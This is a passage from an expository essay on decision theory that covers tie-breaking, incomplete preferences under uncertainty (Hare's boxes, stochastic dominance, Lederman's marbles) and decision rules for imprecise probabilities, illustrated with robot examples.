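The result depends on averaging utilities by their probabilities. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory instead starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible gain above it, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. An agent that dislikes risk might use $r(p)=p^2$. For this agent, corridor A at $p=0.8$ is worth $0.8^2\times 10=6.4$, so corridor B is better and there is no tie.

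Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, shows what happens when such an agent does face one. A horse called Easy Street has a 25% chance of winning. A bet on the horse pays 4 if it wins and 2 if it loses, and a bet against it pays 1 if it wins and 3 if it loses. Both bets have an expected utility of 2.5, and with $r(p)=p^2$ they are also tied:

$$\text{bet on: } 2+\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\times 2=2.125\qquad \text{bet against: } 1+\left(\tfrac34\right)^2\times 2=2.125$$

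If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between them, it has a 7/8 chance of getting at least 2, a 1/2 chance of at least 3 and a 1/8 chance of 4. The coin toss is therefore worth

$$1+\left(\tfrac78\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(\tfrac18\right)^2=2.03125$$

So the agent should take either bet rather than toss a coin to choose between them, because squaring an average gives less than averaging the squares. For instance, the chance of getting at least 3 is 1/4 with one bet and 3/4 with the other. The squares of these chances are 1/16 and 9/16, which average 5/16. The chance with the coin is 1/2, and its square is 4/16.

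Doody thinks this counts against Buchak's theory, because tossing the coin doesn't seem any riskier than taking either bet. It has the same average and variance (0.75) as each bet. The theory's recommendation in his second example is harder to accept. One door has a ticket for each bet and a sure payment of $2.125 behind it, and the agent may take one of the three. Another door has $2.0625 behind it. The agent prefers each prize behind the first door to the money behind the second. But if it expects to pick one of the three at random, the first door is worth only 2, so the theory recommends the second.

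Choosing step by step doesn't clearly help. The agent could compare two of the prizes and then compare the winner with the third, but the value of this procedure is about 2.08 or 2.03, depending on which prize is left out of the first comparison. The agent could also commit to a plan. Doody replies, following Johanna Thoma, that such an agent will end up with nearly the same recommendations as expected utility theory, so there would be little point in using an alternative to it.

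The problem arises because the agent is uncertain which option it will pick later. If a robot knows that it always takes the first prize on the table, the first door is worth 2.125 to it and it has no reason to avoid that door. This is a good answer for a machine with a known rule, but people often don't know how they will pick among things they like equally. It would be strange to call them irrational for that, so Doody's objection still has some force against a theory meant for people.

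### When someone else depends on the rule

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) describes two people who are walking towards each other and must decide on which side to pass. Suppose they are identical robots in a corridor with a north lane and a south lane. Either robot can take either lane, as long as they take different ones. If both follow the rule "take the north lane first", they meet in the north lane. If they also follow the rule "change lanes when blocked", they both move to the south lane, then both move back, and so on for ever.

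If each robot tosses its own fair coin, they land in different lanes half the time. The average number of rounds until they can pass is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\left(\tfrac12\right)^n=2$$

and the chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. The coins have to be independent. Two identical robots that generate their "random" numbers from the same starting value will keep making the same move.

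Some shared rules work. If both robots keep to their own left, they go to opposite sides of the corridor, because they face opposite ways, and pass in the first round. Pettigrew compares the British norm of driving on the left to the shopper's habit of taking the left-hand can, and this example shows why the norm is more useful. The equal-value proof doesn't apply to the robots because it treats the state as independent of the tie-break. Here, the state includes what the other robot does, and that robot is using the same rule.

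Tie-breaking can also matter to someone who is trying to influence the agent. Economists study this in models of Bayesian persuasion, where a sender commits in advance to a way of revealing information and a receiver then acts on it. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) gives the example of a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and who influences what the recruiter learns by suggesting whom to ask for references. To her, rejection is worth 0, a short contract 0.1 and a long contract 1. The recruiter will reject her if he knows she is unqualified, and he is indifferent between the two contracts if he knows she is qualified.

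Full disclosure is worth 0.5 to her if he breaks the tie in her favour, because it gives her an even chance of the long contract, but only 0.05 if he breaks it against her. In that case, no way of revealing information would get her as much as 0.1. Most of these models assume that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that a prediction survives other tie-breaking rules exactly when it survives small errors about the receiver's preferences. Predictions survive both except at a set of payoffs with measure zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be exceptions.

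They warn that real institutions may still produce such payoffs. An official who would be punished for wrongly approving an application, but not for passing it to a superior, might approve it only when certain. An investor who is indifferent between investing in a company and lending to it may find half of each just as good. If the entrepreneur likes that compromise best, her prospects depend on how the investor breaks the three-way tie.

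### How long to spend on a tie

The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the closer two options are in value, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. An agent could therefore spend the most time on its least important decisions, a problem known as Fredkin's paradox. The agent could try to match the time it spends to what is at stake, but working out how much time a decision deserves also takes time, and so does working out how long to spend on that.

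The paradox applies best when the agent already knows the options' values well. If the robot has measured both trolleys carefully and they differ by at most 0.01, it can't lose more than 0.01 by picking. With the tied corridors, however, the robot gains 1.6 by looking first. The regress is less of a problem in practice, because the designers can set a time limit once, such as one second for any low-stakes choice, and it needn't be the best possible limit.

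Lamport argues that no agent can guarantee to make a discrete decision within such a time limit when the decision depends on a continuous quantity. Suppose the two bales are at positions 0 and 1, and an ass that starts at position $x$ is at position $A_t(x)$ after time $t$. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0)=0$ and $A_t(1)=1$. If a small change in the starting point makes only a small change in the later position, then $A_t(x)$ is a continuous function of $x$ and must pass through every value between 0 and 1. For some starting points, the ass is therefore still between the bales at time $t$, however large $t$ is.

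Lamport's more worrying example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing with no barrier. A driver who arrives early enough crosses before the train, and one who arrives late enough waits. By the same reasoning, for some arrival times in between, the car is on the track when the train comes. Such a driver might start to cross, hesitate and brake.

Telling the driver to wait whenever she is unsure doesn't remove the problem, because she then has to decide whether she is unsure, and that decision also depends on a continuous quantity. Random disturbances don't remove it either. They make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but they are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to make it fall. A driver who always waited would be safe, but she would have to wait even when the train was an hour away.

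Long delays can still be very rare. Suppose the ass moves away from the midpoint at a speed proportional to its distance from it, so that this distance grows by a factor of $e^{kt}$ in time $t$. It reaches a bale within that time unless it started within $\tfrac12e^{-kt}$ of the midpoint. If every starting point is equally likely, the probability that it is still undecided is

$$P(\text{undecided at } t)=e^{-kt}$$

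With $k=1$ per second, this is about 1 in 22,000 after ten seconds. Lamport reports the same exponential decline for well-designed computer circuits, which have this problem when a signal arrives while the circuit is reading it. Engineers give the circuit a little more time to decide, so that this failure is much less likely than others. Lamport says it is an open question whether such hesitation ever causes accidents at crossings, since investigators have not looked for it.

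The proof depends on the assumption of continuity. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, a paper on circuits that make such decisions, argues that one must prove continuity for the device in question, and notes that some reasonable models mixing discrete and continuous variables allow a reliable arbiter. Lamport anticipates this objection and responds that physicists generally expect a meaningful theory to be continuous, but he admits he has no general argument covering measurement in quantum mechanics.

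A robot can compare two stored numbers without difficulty because its memory holds only discrete values. The difficulty can arise earlier, when a sensor turns a continuous signal into one of those values. A tie-breaking rule can't help then, because the robot has not yet established that there is a tie.

### Creating a reason by willing it

Picking may seem a poor way to settle an important choice. Ruth Chang asks you to imagine that you could become a trapeze artist or a philosopher and, after weighing everything, have no more reason to do one than the other. You could toss a coin or go over your reasons again, but Chang thinks you can also create a new reason. You might secretly love sequins, for example, and by an act of will make that your reason for joining the circus. She calls this a voluntarist reason, unlike given reasons, which come from your desires or from the facts.

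It is hard to explain how you decide which reason to create. You could just as well have committed to a love of quiet libraries and become a philosopher. Your given reasons don't favour either commitment, so it seems you have to pick one. Willing a reason would then only move the picking to an earlier step.

Chang makes a better point about what happens after the choice. She distinguishes willing a reason from plumping for an option, because when you will a reason you commit yourself to something you care about and so shape who you are. Suppose the two careers were tied at 8 and your commitment added 0.5 to the trapeze. If someone then made the philosophy job better by 0.2, you would stay with the trapeze, which is how committed people often behave. With two cans of soup, it would be silly to refuse a discount on the right-hand can because you had committed yourself to the left one. Her account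 therefore fits careers better than ordinary ties, and in a 2014 talk she presented it as an account of options that are on a par rather than exactly equal.

Swanepoel and Corks argue that the ability to break a tie by creating a voluntarist reason is a mark of agency. They conclude that AI currently lacks this mark because it breaks ties using logic, mathematics, an arbitrary feature or a random number, and none of these is an act of will.

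Swanepoel and Corks's main example is a manager with two equally good job applicants. She decides to make one applicant's membership of a debating club her reason for hiring that person. They accept that her choice may look arbitrary to an observer, but they regard it as a full exercise of her agency. If debating is useful in the job, however, she already had a reason to prefer that applicant and there was no tie. If it isn't, the other applicant could fairly complain, and a coin toss would have treated the two alike.

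The evidence about machines also comes from classifiers that count votes and do only the task they were trained for, so it doesn't show what other systems could do. A designer could build an agent that selects a consideration when its other reasons are balanced, gives it extra weight and keeps that weight in later choices. The agent would then resist small improvements to the other option, much as the committed trapeze artist does. Swanepoel and Corks would presumably deny that it had willed anything, because they think that an agent needs a sense of itself and that machines have none. They may be right, but they would need to defend this claim about self-consciousness on grounds other than how machines break ties.

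## Incomplete preferences when outcomes are uncertain

The hospital robot can't rank the corridors even though it knows the outcome of taking each one. An agent with incomplete preferences may also be uncertain about the outcomes of its acts. The philosopher Caspar Hare developed two ways to extend expected utility theory to such agents, and they give different answers about a very simple choice.

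### Two closed boxes and a dollar

Suppose you have no preference between a skiing holiday, A, and a beach holiday, B. Let A+ and B+ be the same holidays with an extra dollar. You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but you have no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening".

In Hare's game, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets A and which gets B. You don't see the result. A second toss decides which box gets a dollar, and you see the dollar go into the right-hand box. You may take one box.

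| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A+ | B+ |
| Take the left box | B | A |

Each column has a probability of one half. You may obviously take the right box, but must you?

The argument that you must rests on a theory Hare calls prospectism. Prospectism uses the coherent completions of your preferences, the ways of filling the gaps without reversing any preference you already have. For example, one completion ranks A+ and A above B, and another ranks B above both. Each completion has its own utility function $u$.

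1. You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, so $u(A^+)>u(A)$ and $u(B^+)>u(B)$ under every completion.
2. The right box is worth $\tfrac12u(A^+)+\tfrac12u(B^+)$, and the left box is worth $\tfrac12u(A)+\tfrac12u(B)$.
3. So the right box has the higher expected utility under every completion.
4. An act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one completion.
5. So you must take the right box.

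The argument that you may take either box appeals to what you would think if you could look inside.

1. Either the right box holds A+ and the left box holds B, or the right box holds B+ and the left box holds A.
2. You have no preference between the boxes in either case.
3. So you know that you would have no preference if you were fully informed.
4. You may defer to the preferences you would have if you were fully informed.
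5. So you may take either box.

Hare's other theory, deferentialism, generalises this argument by letting you use a different completion in each state, once all the completions are on a common scale. If you use one that favours the beach when A is in the right box, and one that favours skiing when B is there, the left box ranks higher.

A review of Hare's 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a rescuer who can save one person in three hours or another in two and a half. Suppose she doesn't know which person is in which place, but would have no preference between the two rescues if she knew. Deferentialism allows her to go to either place. Prospectism requires her to make the quicker rescue if each arrangement is equally likely.

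### Comparing the boxes state by state

Bales and colleagues defend the view that you may take either box. They call an act competitive if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Under their principle of Competitiveness, any competitive act is permissible. Both boxes are competitive, but prospectism permits taking only one of them, so it violates the principle.

Bales and colleagues see the principle as an extension of dominance reasoning, on which you should take an act that does at least as well in every state and better in some. Suppose one act gives you A+ whatever happens, and another gives you A in one state and B in the other. Ordinary dominance doesn't apply, because you don't rank A+ against B, but they think you must take the first act. They explain this by Strong Competitiveness, which requires you to take a competitive act if some acts are competitive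 and others are not. But it isn't obvious that someone torn between skiing and the beach must give up an even chance of the beach for a dollar.

Doody questions the analogy with dominance in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019). If two options do equally well in every state, there is no reason to prefer either, but if their outcomes are incomparable in every state, there may still be more reason to choose one than the other.

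Strong Competitiveness also leads in a circle. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe three gambles on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 has a better outcome than gamble 2 in state 1, and you have no preference between their outcomes in the other states. Gamble 2 compares with gamble 3 in the same way, and so does gamble 3 with gamble 1. Yet all three give you the same chances of the same outcomes. Competitiveness avoids this objection because it is only a rule about what you may do.

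Francis and Gustafsson also reject a principle they call statewise maximality, a close relative of Competitiveness. Under this principle, you needn't prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which you prefer its outcome. They instead defend stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer a gamble to any gamble it stochastically dominates. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives you at least as high a chance of something you like at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance.

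For example, suppose one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but the first is still the better choice because it offers an even chance of $4 instead of $3 and an even chance of $2 instead of $1. The right box likewise offers an even chance of A+ instead of A and of B+ instead of B. Ralf Bader had already defended this use of stochastic dominance in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Stochastic dominance supports taking the right box without relying on completions.

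Francis and Gustafsson then test the premise that you may defer to your informed self. Suppose one gamble gives you A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives you A on heads and A+ on tails. You know you won't be indifferent between them once you have seen how the coin landed, but you should be indifferent now. A defender of the premise could say that you may defer only about some attitudes, such as having no preference, but would have to explain why you may defer about those and not others.

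Miriam Schoenfield defends the permission to take either box differently, arguing that decision theory should help us get outcomes we value more, and you know that taking the right box won't get you a more valuable outcome. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a choice between becoming a well-paid lawyer and a fulfilled poet, where a coin decides which box leads to which career and the right box adds $1 to the salary. Both boxes offer the same chance of fulfilment, but the right box offers slightly more money. So what you care about in the outcomes favours the right box, even though you can't rank the careers.

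Bales and colleagues show that counting advantages separately can go wrong. Suppose the prizes are vouchers for a suit shop and a casual clothes shop, and the right box has an extra dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher is in the left box and both boxes also contain a suit. You value a suit together with casual clothes far more than any other combination. The two boxes give you equal chances of each voucher and of a suit, but you should take the left box despite the dollar, because only that box can give you the combination. The example is a problem for an argument that favors the dollar by counting advantages separately, but not for prospectism or stochastic dominance, which both compare whole outcomes.

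Hare also supports prospectism by comparing his game with a simpler one. In the simpler game, a coin decides whether a single box holds A or B, and you may take the box with or without a dollar. You should obviously take the dollar, and these two choices have the same prospects (the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities) as the right and left boxes, respectively. Bales and colleagues reply that in the simpler game you should take the dollar however the coin is weighted, but prospectism requires you to take it in the two-box game only if the coin is fair.

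They are nearly right about this. Let $p$ be the probability that A is in the right box, and let $d$ be what the dollar is worth:

$$EU(\text{right})-EU(\text{left})=d+(1-2p)\,(u(B)-u(A))$$

At $p=\tfrac12$, the difference is $d$. Suppose the completions disagree by up to $200 in either direction about how much better one holiday is than the other. The left box then becomes permissible once $p$ is more than 0.0025 away from one half. The requirement has to lapse somewhere, though such a small margin may make it look fragile. At $p=0$, you know that you are choosing between B+ and A, and everyone in the dispute agrees that you may take either.

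### Paying to avoid a die roll

Doody has a stronger objection to prospectism. Suppose the bonus is $20, which still isn't enough to settle your choice of holiday. You can pay $2.50 for the right box, which leaves you with its holiday and $17.50. Or you can roll a die for free and get the left box if it lands on 1, and the right box with the full $20 if it lands on anything else.

| | Heads, die lands 1 | Heads, die lands 2–6 | Tails, die lands 1 | Tails, die lands 2–6 |
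|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

Rolling never gives you a worse outcome than paying, and five times in six it gives you a better one. But both options offer an even chance of each holiday, and rolling adds an average bonus of about $16.67. If you value small sums in proportion to their size, paying is worth about 83 cents more than rolling under every completion, so prospectism forbids you to roll.

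In Hare's game, a prospectist can say that you have no reason to take the left box. You do have a reason to roll the die, since you will probably get something you prefer. Doody adds that you could get the same prospects by taking the left box with a five-in-six chance of an extra $20. Prospectism must rate this option the same as rolling, even though rolling will probably turn out better than paying and this option never will. The theory therefore gives this advantage of rolling no weight.

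A prospectist can answer that it shouldn't have any. When the die lands on 1, you lose $17.50 and swap one holiday for the other, but the swap is equally likely to go either way. If you ignore the swap, the bet gains $2.50 five times in six and loses $17.50 once in six, which is a bad bet. This seems a good reply, but it depends on the claim that equally likely swaps between incomparable outcomes cancel out, which supporters of Competitiveness deny.

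A compromise would require you to take the bonus in Hare's game but permit you to roll the die here. Doody finds that under this compromise, replacing a bonus with one you like less can make an option permissible. Suppose the right box has an extra $2, and you can add either a dollar or a lottery ticket to the left box. The ticket has a tiny chance of paying a million dollars, and you would rather have the dollar. With the dollar in the left box, you have no reason to choose that box and must take the right one. With the ticket, the left box might turn out much better, so you may take it.

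### Conditions that cannot all be met

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody first turns Hare's game into a conflict between four conditions:

- Neutrality: you should be indifferent between options that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- Strict dominance: you should prefer an option that does better in every state.
- Sensitivity to sweetening: if you are indifferent between two options, anything you prefer to one you should also prefer to the other.
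- Never worse: you needn't prefer one option to another that never does worse.

Neutrality requires you to be indifferent between the boxes before anyone adds a bonus. Strict dominance requires you to prefer the right box with the bonus to the right box without it. Sensitivity to sweetening then requires you to prefer the right box with the bonus to the left box, but the last condition allows you not to.

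Doody doesn't think this result is very serious, because anyone attracted to Neutrality already has grounds for rejecting the last condition, and anyone attracted to that condition already has grounds for rejecting Neutrality. He replaces both with conditions that are harder to deny. Under one of them, you needn't prefer option A to option B if B never does worse than A and has a better than even chance of doing better.

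The other, Orthogonal Equipoise, applies when you can compare two options' outcomes in every state. You should be indifferent between the options if the amounts by which each might do better than the other, weighted by probability, are equal. For example, if you already have a closed box with a holiday in it, and you value a dollar and a lottery ticket equally, you should be indifferent between adding the dollar and adding the ticket, even though you don't know which holiday is in the box.

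Doody uses two buttons to show that this condition, together with transitivity and dominance, requires you to take the bonus. Pressing the first button gets you A on heads, and not pressing it gets you A on tails. Pressing the second gets you B on tails, and not pressing it gets you B on heads. So pressing both gets you A on heads and B on tails, while pressing neither gets you B on heads and A on tails. These two options are the same as Hare's boxes.

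Pressing only the first button gives you both holidays on heads and nothing on tails. Compared with pressing neither, you gain A on heads and lose A on tails, so you should be indifferent. Compared with pressing both, you gain B on heads and lose B on tails, so you should again be indifferent. You should therefore be indifferent between pressing both and pressing neither, and a bonus for either should make you prefer that option. The argument doesn't require comparing skiing with the beach, but it assumes that having one holiday doesn't change what the other is worth to you.

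Doody returns to the die roll to reach a contradiction. He also assumes that you value small sums in proportion to their size and don't mind risk.

1. You should prefer paying for the right box to taking the left box with $17. By the button argument, the difference in holidays doesn't matter, and paying leaves you with $17.50.
2. You should prefer the left box with $17 to the left box with a five-in-six chance of $20.25, which is worth $16.875.
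3. You should prefer the left box with that chance of $20.25 to rolling for the boxes. If the die lands on 1, both give you the left box. Otherwise, the difference in holidays again doesn't matter, and $20.25 is more than $20.
4. So, by transitivity, you should prefer paying to rolling. But rolling never does worse and probably does better, so you needn't.

At least one of the conditions has to go, and each has its cost:

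| Condition given up | What you must then accept |
|---|---|
| Never worse, likely better | You must sometimes pay to avoid an option that can't turn out worse and will probably turn out better |
| Orthogonal Equipoise | Being torn between two holidays can affect your choice between two sums of money, even though you get the same holiday either way |
| Dominance | You needn't prefer an option that you know will never do worse and may do better |
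| Transitivity, including sensitivity to sweetening | Your preferences may not line up from one comparison to the next, and someone may be able to exploit this |

Prospectists must give up the first condition. Doody thinks that people who compare options state by state should give up transitivity. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019), he argues that giving up transitivity carries a more serious risk of losing money through a series of trades than incomplete preferences alone.

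### Marbles and matchsticks

A further puzzle doesn't depend on which state leads to which outcome. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) imagines Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks. She likes having more of either and doesn't mind risk. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and the same is true of trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Someone offers to toss a coin to decide which of these trades she makes.

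Lederman calls this the Hard Game. On average, Mira gains one marble and one matchstick, so it seems she should prefer to play. But she doesn't prefer either of the possible results to what she has, so by Negative Dominance she shouldn't prefer the game either. Lederman shows that two other plausible principles require her to prefer it. One is the independence axiom. The other is that she should be indifferent between a gamble and its average result when only marbles or only matchsticks are at stake.

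1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die roll that decides which of these four things happens.
3. Now improve the game. If she loses four matchsticks, she also gets four marbles, and if she loses four marbles, she also gets four matchsticks. She should prefer this game to what she has.
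4. In half the cases, she now wins four matchsticks and loses either four marbles or none. On average, she loses two marbles. In the other half, she wins four marbles and on average loses two matchsticks.
5. By independence, she can replace each half with its average, which gives the Hard Game. So she should prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

Stochastic dominance doesn't settle this puzzle. Lederman accepts that you must take the bonus in Hare's game, but he still finds Negative Dominance plausible.

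The puzzle's setting also raises a problem for Competitiveness. Suppose that in one coin toss, Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. On average, she gains nothing from the first and one marble from the second, so she should take the second. But she doesn't prefer the second toss's outcome on either heads or tails, so Competitiveness permits her to take the first.

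Deferentialism does worse. It allows Mira to turn down a coin toss that wins her 100 matchsticks on heads and costs her one on tails. She can use a completion that gives matchsticks a weight of 0.001 when the coin lands heads and another that gives them a weight of 0.999 when it lands tails, so the toss is worth

$$\tfrac12(0.001\times100)-\tfrac12(0.999\times1)\approx-0.45$$

Only matchsticks are at stake, so gaps in her preferences shouldn't matter. This is a strong reason to reject deferentialism as a general theory.

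If Mira gives up Negative Dominance, she can use prospectism's method of comparing options under every completion. But then, as Lederman points out, she must prefer a coin toss between two swaps to keeping what she has, when she prefers neither swap. It would be odd if she could refuse both swaps when offered them directly, yet had to accept a coin toss between them.

Prospectists can deny that Mira could refuse both swaps. If a matchstick is worth $a$ and a marble is worth $b$, the swaps are worth $4a-2b$ and $4b-2a$. These add up to $2a+2b$, so at least one swap is an improvement under every completion of this kind. Mira would have to accept one of the swaps when offered both, even though she could refuse either one on its own. Lederman discusses Isaac Levi's similar theory and finds this result implausible.

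Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday to a gamble with an even chance of either $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so you might well prefer the first job to the gamble even if you don't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible packages, which Negative Dominance rules out. They think the principle gives too much weight to overall rankings of the packages and too little to the money and holidays those rankings depend on.

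Lederman also shows that Mira could keep both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance if she gave up independence. She would still treat a gamble as equal to its average whenever she could rank all its prizes. But an explanation of why independence fails is still missing. Theories of risk aversion don't provide one, because Mira doesn't mind risk.

One could also conclude from the puzzle that rational preferences must be complete, but Lederman thinks it is only weak evidence for this. We can easily tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, and our difficulty in comparing the worth of two casino gambles doesn't cast doubt on how we compare the bundles. Rankings of outcomes and rankings of gambles may likewise follow different rules.

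### Choosing before the dispute is over

Philosophers have not agreed on a theory for these cases. Doody suspects that every available theory has significant drawbacks, and Lederman leaves open which principle to give up in Mira's case. In Hare's game, the argument that the agent should take the bonus is stronger than the argument that she may leave it. This is because the button argument supports taking the bonus without requiring her to rank the prizes, and simple gambles over marbles and matchsticks count against Competitiveness.

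An agent can act without first settling which theory is correct. Any act permissible under prospectism is also permissible under deferentialism, because deferentialism lets the agent use the same completion for every state. Suppose the hospital robot comes to two unmarked doors, one to the quick corridor and one to the quiet corridor. The two arrangements are equally likely, and the right-hand door is ten seconds closer. Both theories permit the robot to go right. Similarly, Mira may play the Hard Game even if Negative Dominance rules out preferring it.

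Prospectism still leaves some options unranked, such as A+ and B when the agent knows which is which. An ensemble version tries to choose between such options by considering all the completions together. One simple way is to count how many completions rank each option higher. If A+ is above A, there are five ways to place B, and A+ is above B in three of them, tied in one and below in one. If the agent therefore chooses A+, it won't trade A+ for B and then B for A, which is the kind of sequence Martin Peterson's money pump against prospectism relies on.

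But the count depends on which outcomes the agent includes. Adding B+ gives thirteen completions, with A+ above B in eleven of them, although nothing about A+ or B has changed. Counting also ranks two outcomes between which the agent has no preference. In Hare's game, counting makes no difference, because every completion already ranks the right box higher.

An agent with incomplete preferences also has to be careful with free information. If the robot learns where each door leads, it will have no preference between the doors. If it then picks at random, it will walk the extra ten seconds half the time and still have the same chance of reaching each corridor as before. It should either go right without looking or decide in advance to go right whatever it finds.

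## Decision rules for an agent with a range of probabilities

The delivery robot whose reports put $p$ between 0.6 and 0.9 can rank every outcome, unlike the holidaymaker torn between skiing and the beach. It lacks only a single probability to average them with. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) divides the rules for such agents into two groups. Rules in the first group rank all the options, while rules in the second eliminate some options and don't choose among the rest. Practical work had mostly used the first group, partly because incomparable options make the computation harder.

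### Seven rules

Let $\mathcal P$ be the credal set and $E_P(a)$ the expected utility of option $a$ under the probability function $P$. The lowest and highest expected utilities of $a$ are

$$\underline E(a)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}E_P(a)\qquad\qquad \overline E(a)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}E_P(a)$$

Four rules give each option a score, so they normally name one option, though two may tie:

- Γ-maximin takes the option with the highest $\underline E(a)$. Economists call this maxmin expected utility.
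- Γ-maximax takes the option with the highest $\overline E(a)$.
- The Hurwicz rule takes the option with the highest $\lambda\underline E(a)+(1-\lambda)\overline E(a)$, where $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight the agent gives to the lowest value.
- Minimax expected regret takes the option with the lowest value of $\max_{P}\,[\max_b E_P(b)-E_P(a)]$. The part in brackets is how far $a$ falls short of the best option under $P$.

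The other three rules may leave several options:

- Interval dominance permits $a$ if $\overline E(a)\ge\underline E(b)$ for every option $b$.
- Maximality permits $a$ if, for every option $b$, there is some $P$ with $E_P(a)\ge E_P(b)$.
- E-admissibility permits $a$ if there is some $P$ with $E_P(a)\ge E_P(b)$ for every option $b$.

Maximality and E-admissibility differ only in the order of "every $b$" and "some $P$". Maximality permits $a$ if, for each rival, some committee member ranks $a$ at least as high, even if it is a different member each time, while E-admissibility requires a single member who ranks $a$ at the top.

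Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, first removes any option that is never better than some rival and sometimes worse. He then proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. His example has six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. Interval dominance leaves five bets, maximality four and E-admissibility three. Maximality removes the fifth bet because it has lower expected utility than one particular rival at every probability in the range. Interval dominance keeps it because the two bets' ranges of expected utility overlap. Interval dominance is useful as a first filter because it needs only two calculations per option, whereas maximality compares every pair, and it never removes an option that the stricter rules would keep.

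### Four corridors

Suppose the robot has two more corridors to choose from. Corridor C, which replaces the C of the earlier example, is worth 4 if A is clear and 12 if A is blocked, perhaps because other machines crowd into it whenever A is open. Corridor D shares a doorway with A and is worth 8.5 if A is clear and 5 if A is blocked. Each corridor's expected utility is linear in $p$, so its lowest and highest values are at the ends of the range. Its greatest regret is also at one of the ends.

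| | A is clear | A is blocked | Expected utility at $p=0.6$ | Expected utility at $p=0.9$ | Regret at $p=0.6$ | Regret at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| D | 8.5 | 5 | 7.1 | 8.15 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The rules give these answers:

| Rule | Corridors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | B | Its lowest value is 8, against 7.1 for D, 6 for A and 4.8 for C |
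| Γ-maximax | A | Its highest value is 9, against 8.15 for D, 8 for B and 7.2 for C |
| Hurwicz | A if $\lambda<1/3$, B if $\lambda>1/3$ | A scores $9-3\lambda$ and B scores 8 |
| Minimax expected regret | D | Its maximum regret is 0.9, against 1 for B, 2 for A and 4.2 for C |
| Interval dominance | A, B, D | C's highest value, 7.2, is below B's lowest |
| Maximality | A, B, D | B beats C at every $p$ in the range, and no other corridor loses throughout to a single rival |
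| E-admissibility | A, B | B is best up to $p=0.8$ and A is best from there on |

The rules disagree about D because it is a compromise. It beats A when $p$ is below about 0.77 and beats B when $p$ is above about 0.86, so neither corridor is better than D across the whole range, and maximality permits it. But D never beats both at the same value of $p$, so no committee member ranks it first and E-admissibility excludes it. At 0.8, for example, A and B are both worth 8 and D is worth 7.8. Minimax regret selects D because it is never far behind whichever corridor is best.

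The robot could do better than D by drawing lots. If it takes A with a probability of 30% and B with a probability of 70%, it can expect 8.6 when A is clear and 5.6 when A is blocked, which is more than D gives in either case. Troffaes uses a similar argument to suggest that maximality permits too much. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option in this way, because the member who ranks that option first also ranks it at least as high as any mixture of the others. If lotteries were available, even the minimax regret rule would no longer select D, because taking A with a probability of one third and B otherwise has a maximum regret of only about 0.67.

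Peter Walley (1991) proved that maximality and E-admissibility agree if every lottery over the options is itself an option and the credal set includes its own boundary. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that the two rules can still differ if part of the boundary is missing. This exception doesn't apply to the robot, because its range includes both endpoints, 0.6 and 0.9.

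Whether lotteries are available depends on the case. A robot with a random number generator has little justification for taking D, though a hospital that must print one fixed route on a map might have more. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, thinks lotteries usually aren't available, and points out that if they always were, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Bradley also asks why an option's failure on a longer menu should count against it on a shorter one.

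### The case for caution

The best-known support for caution comes from an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one marble, and each bet pays 1 if you win:

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
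| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

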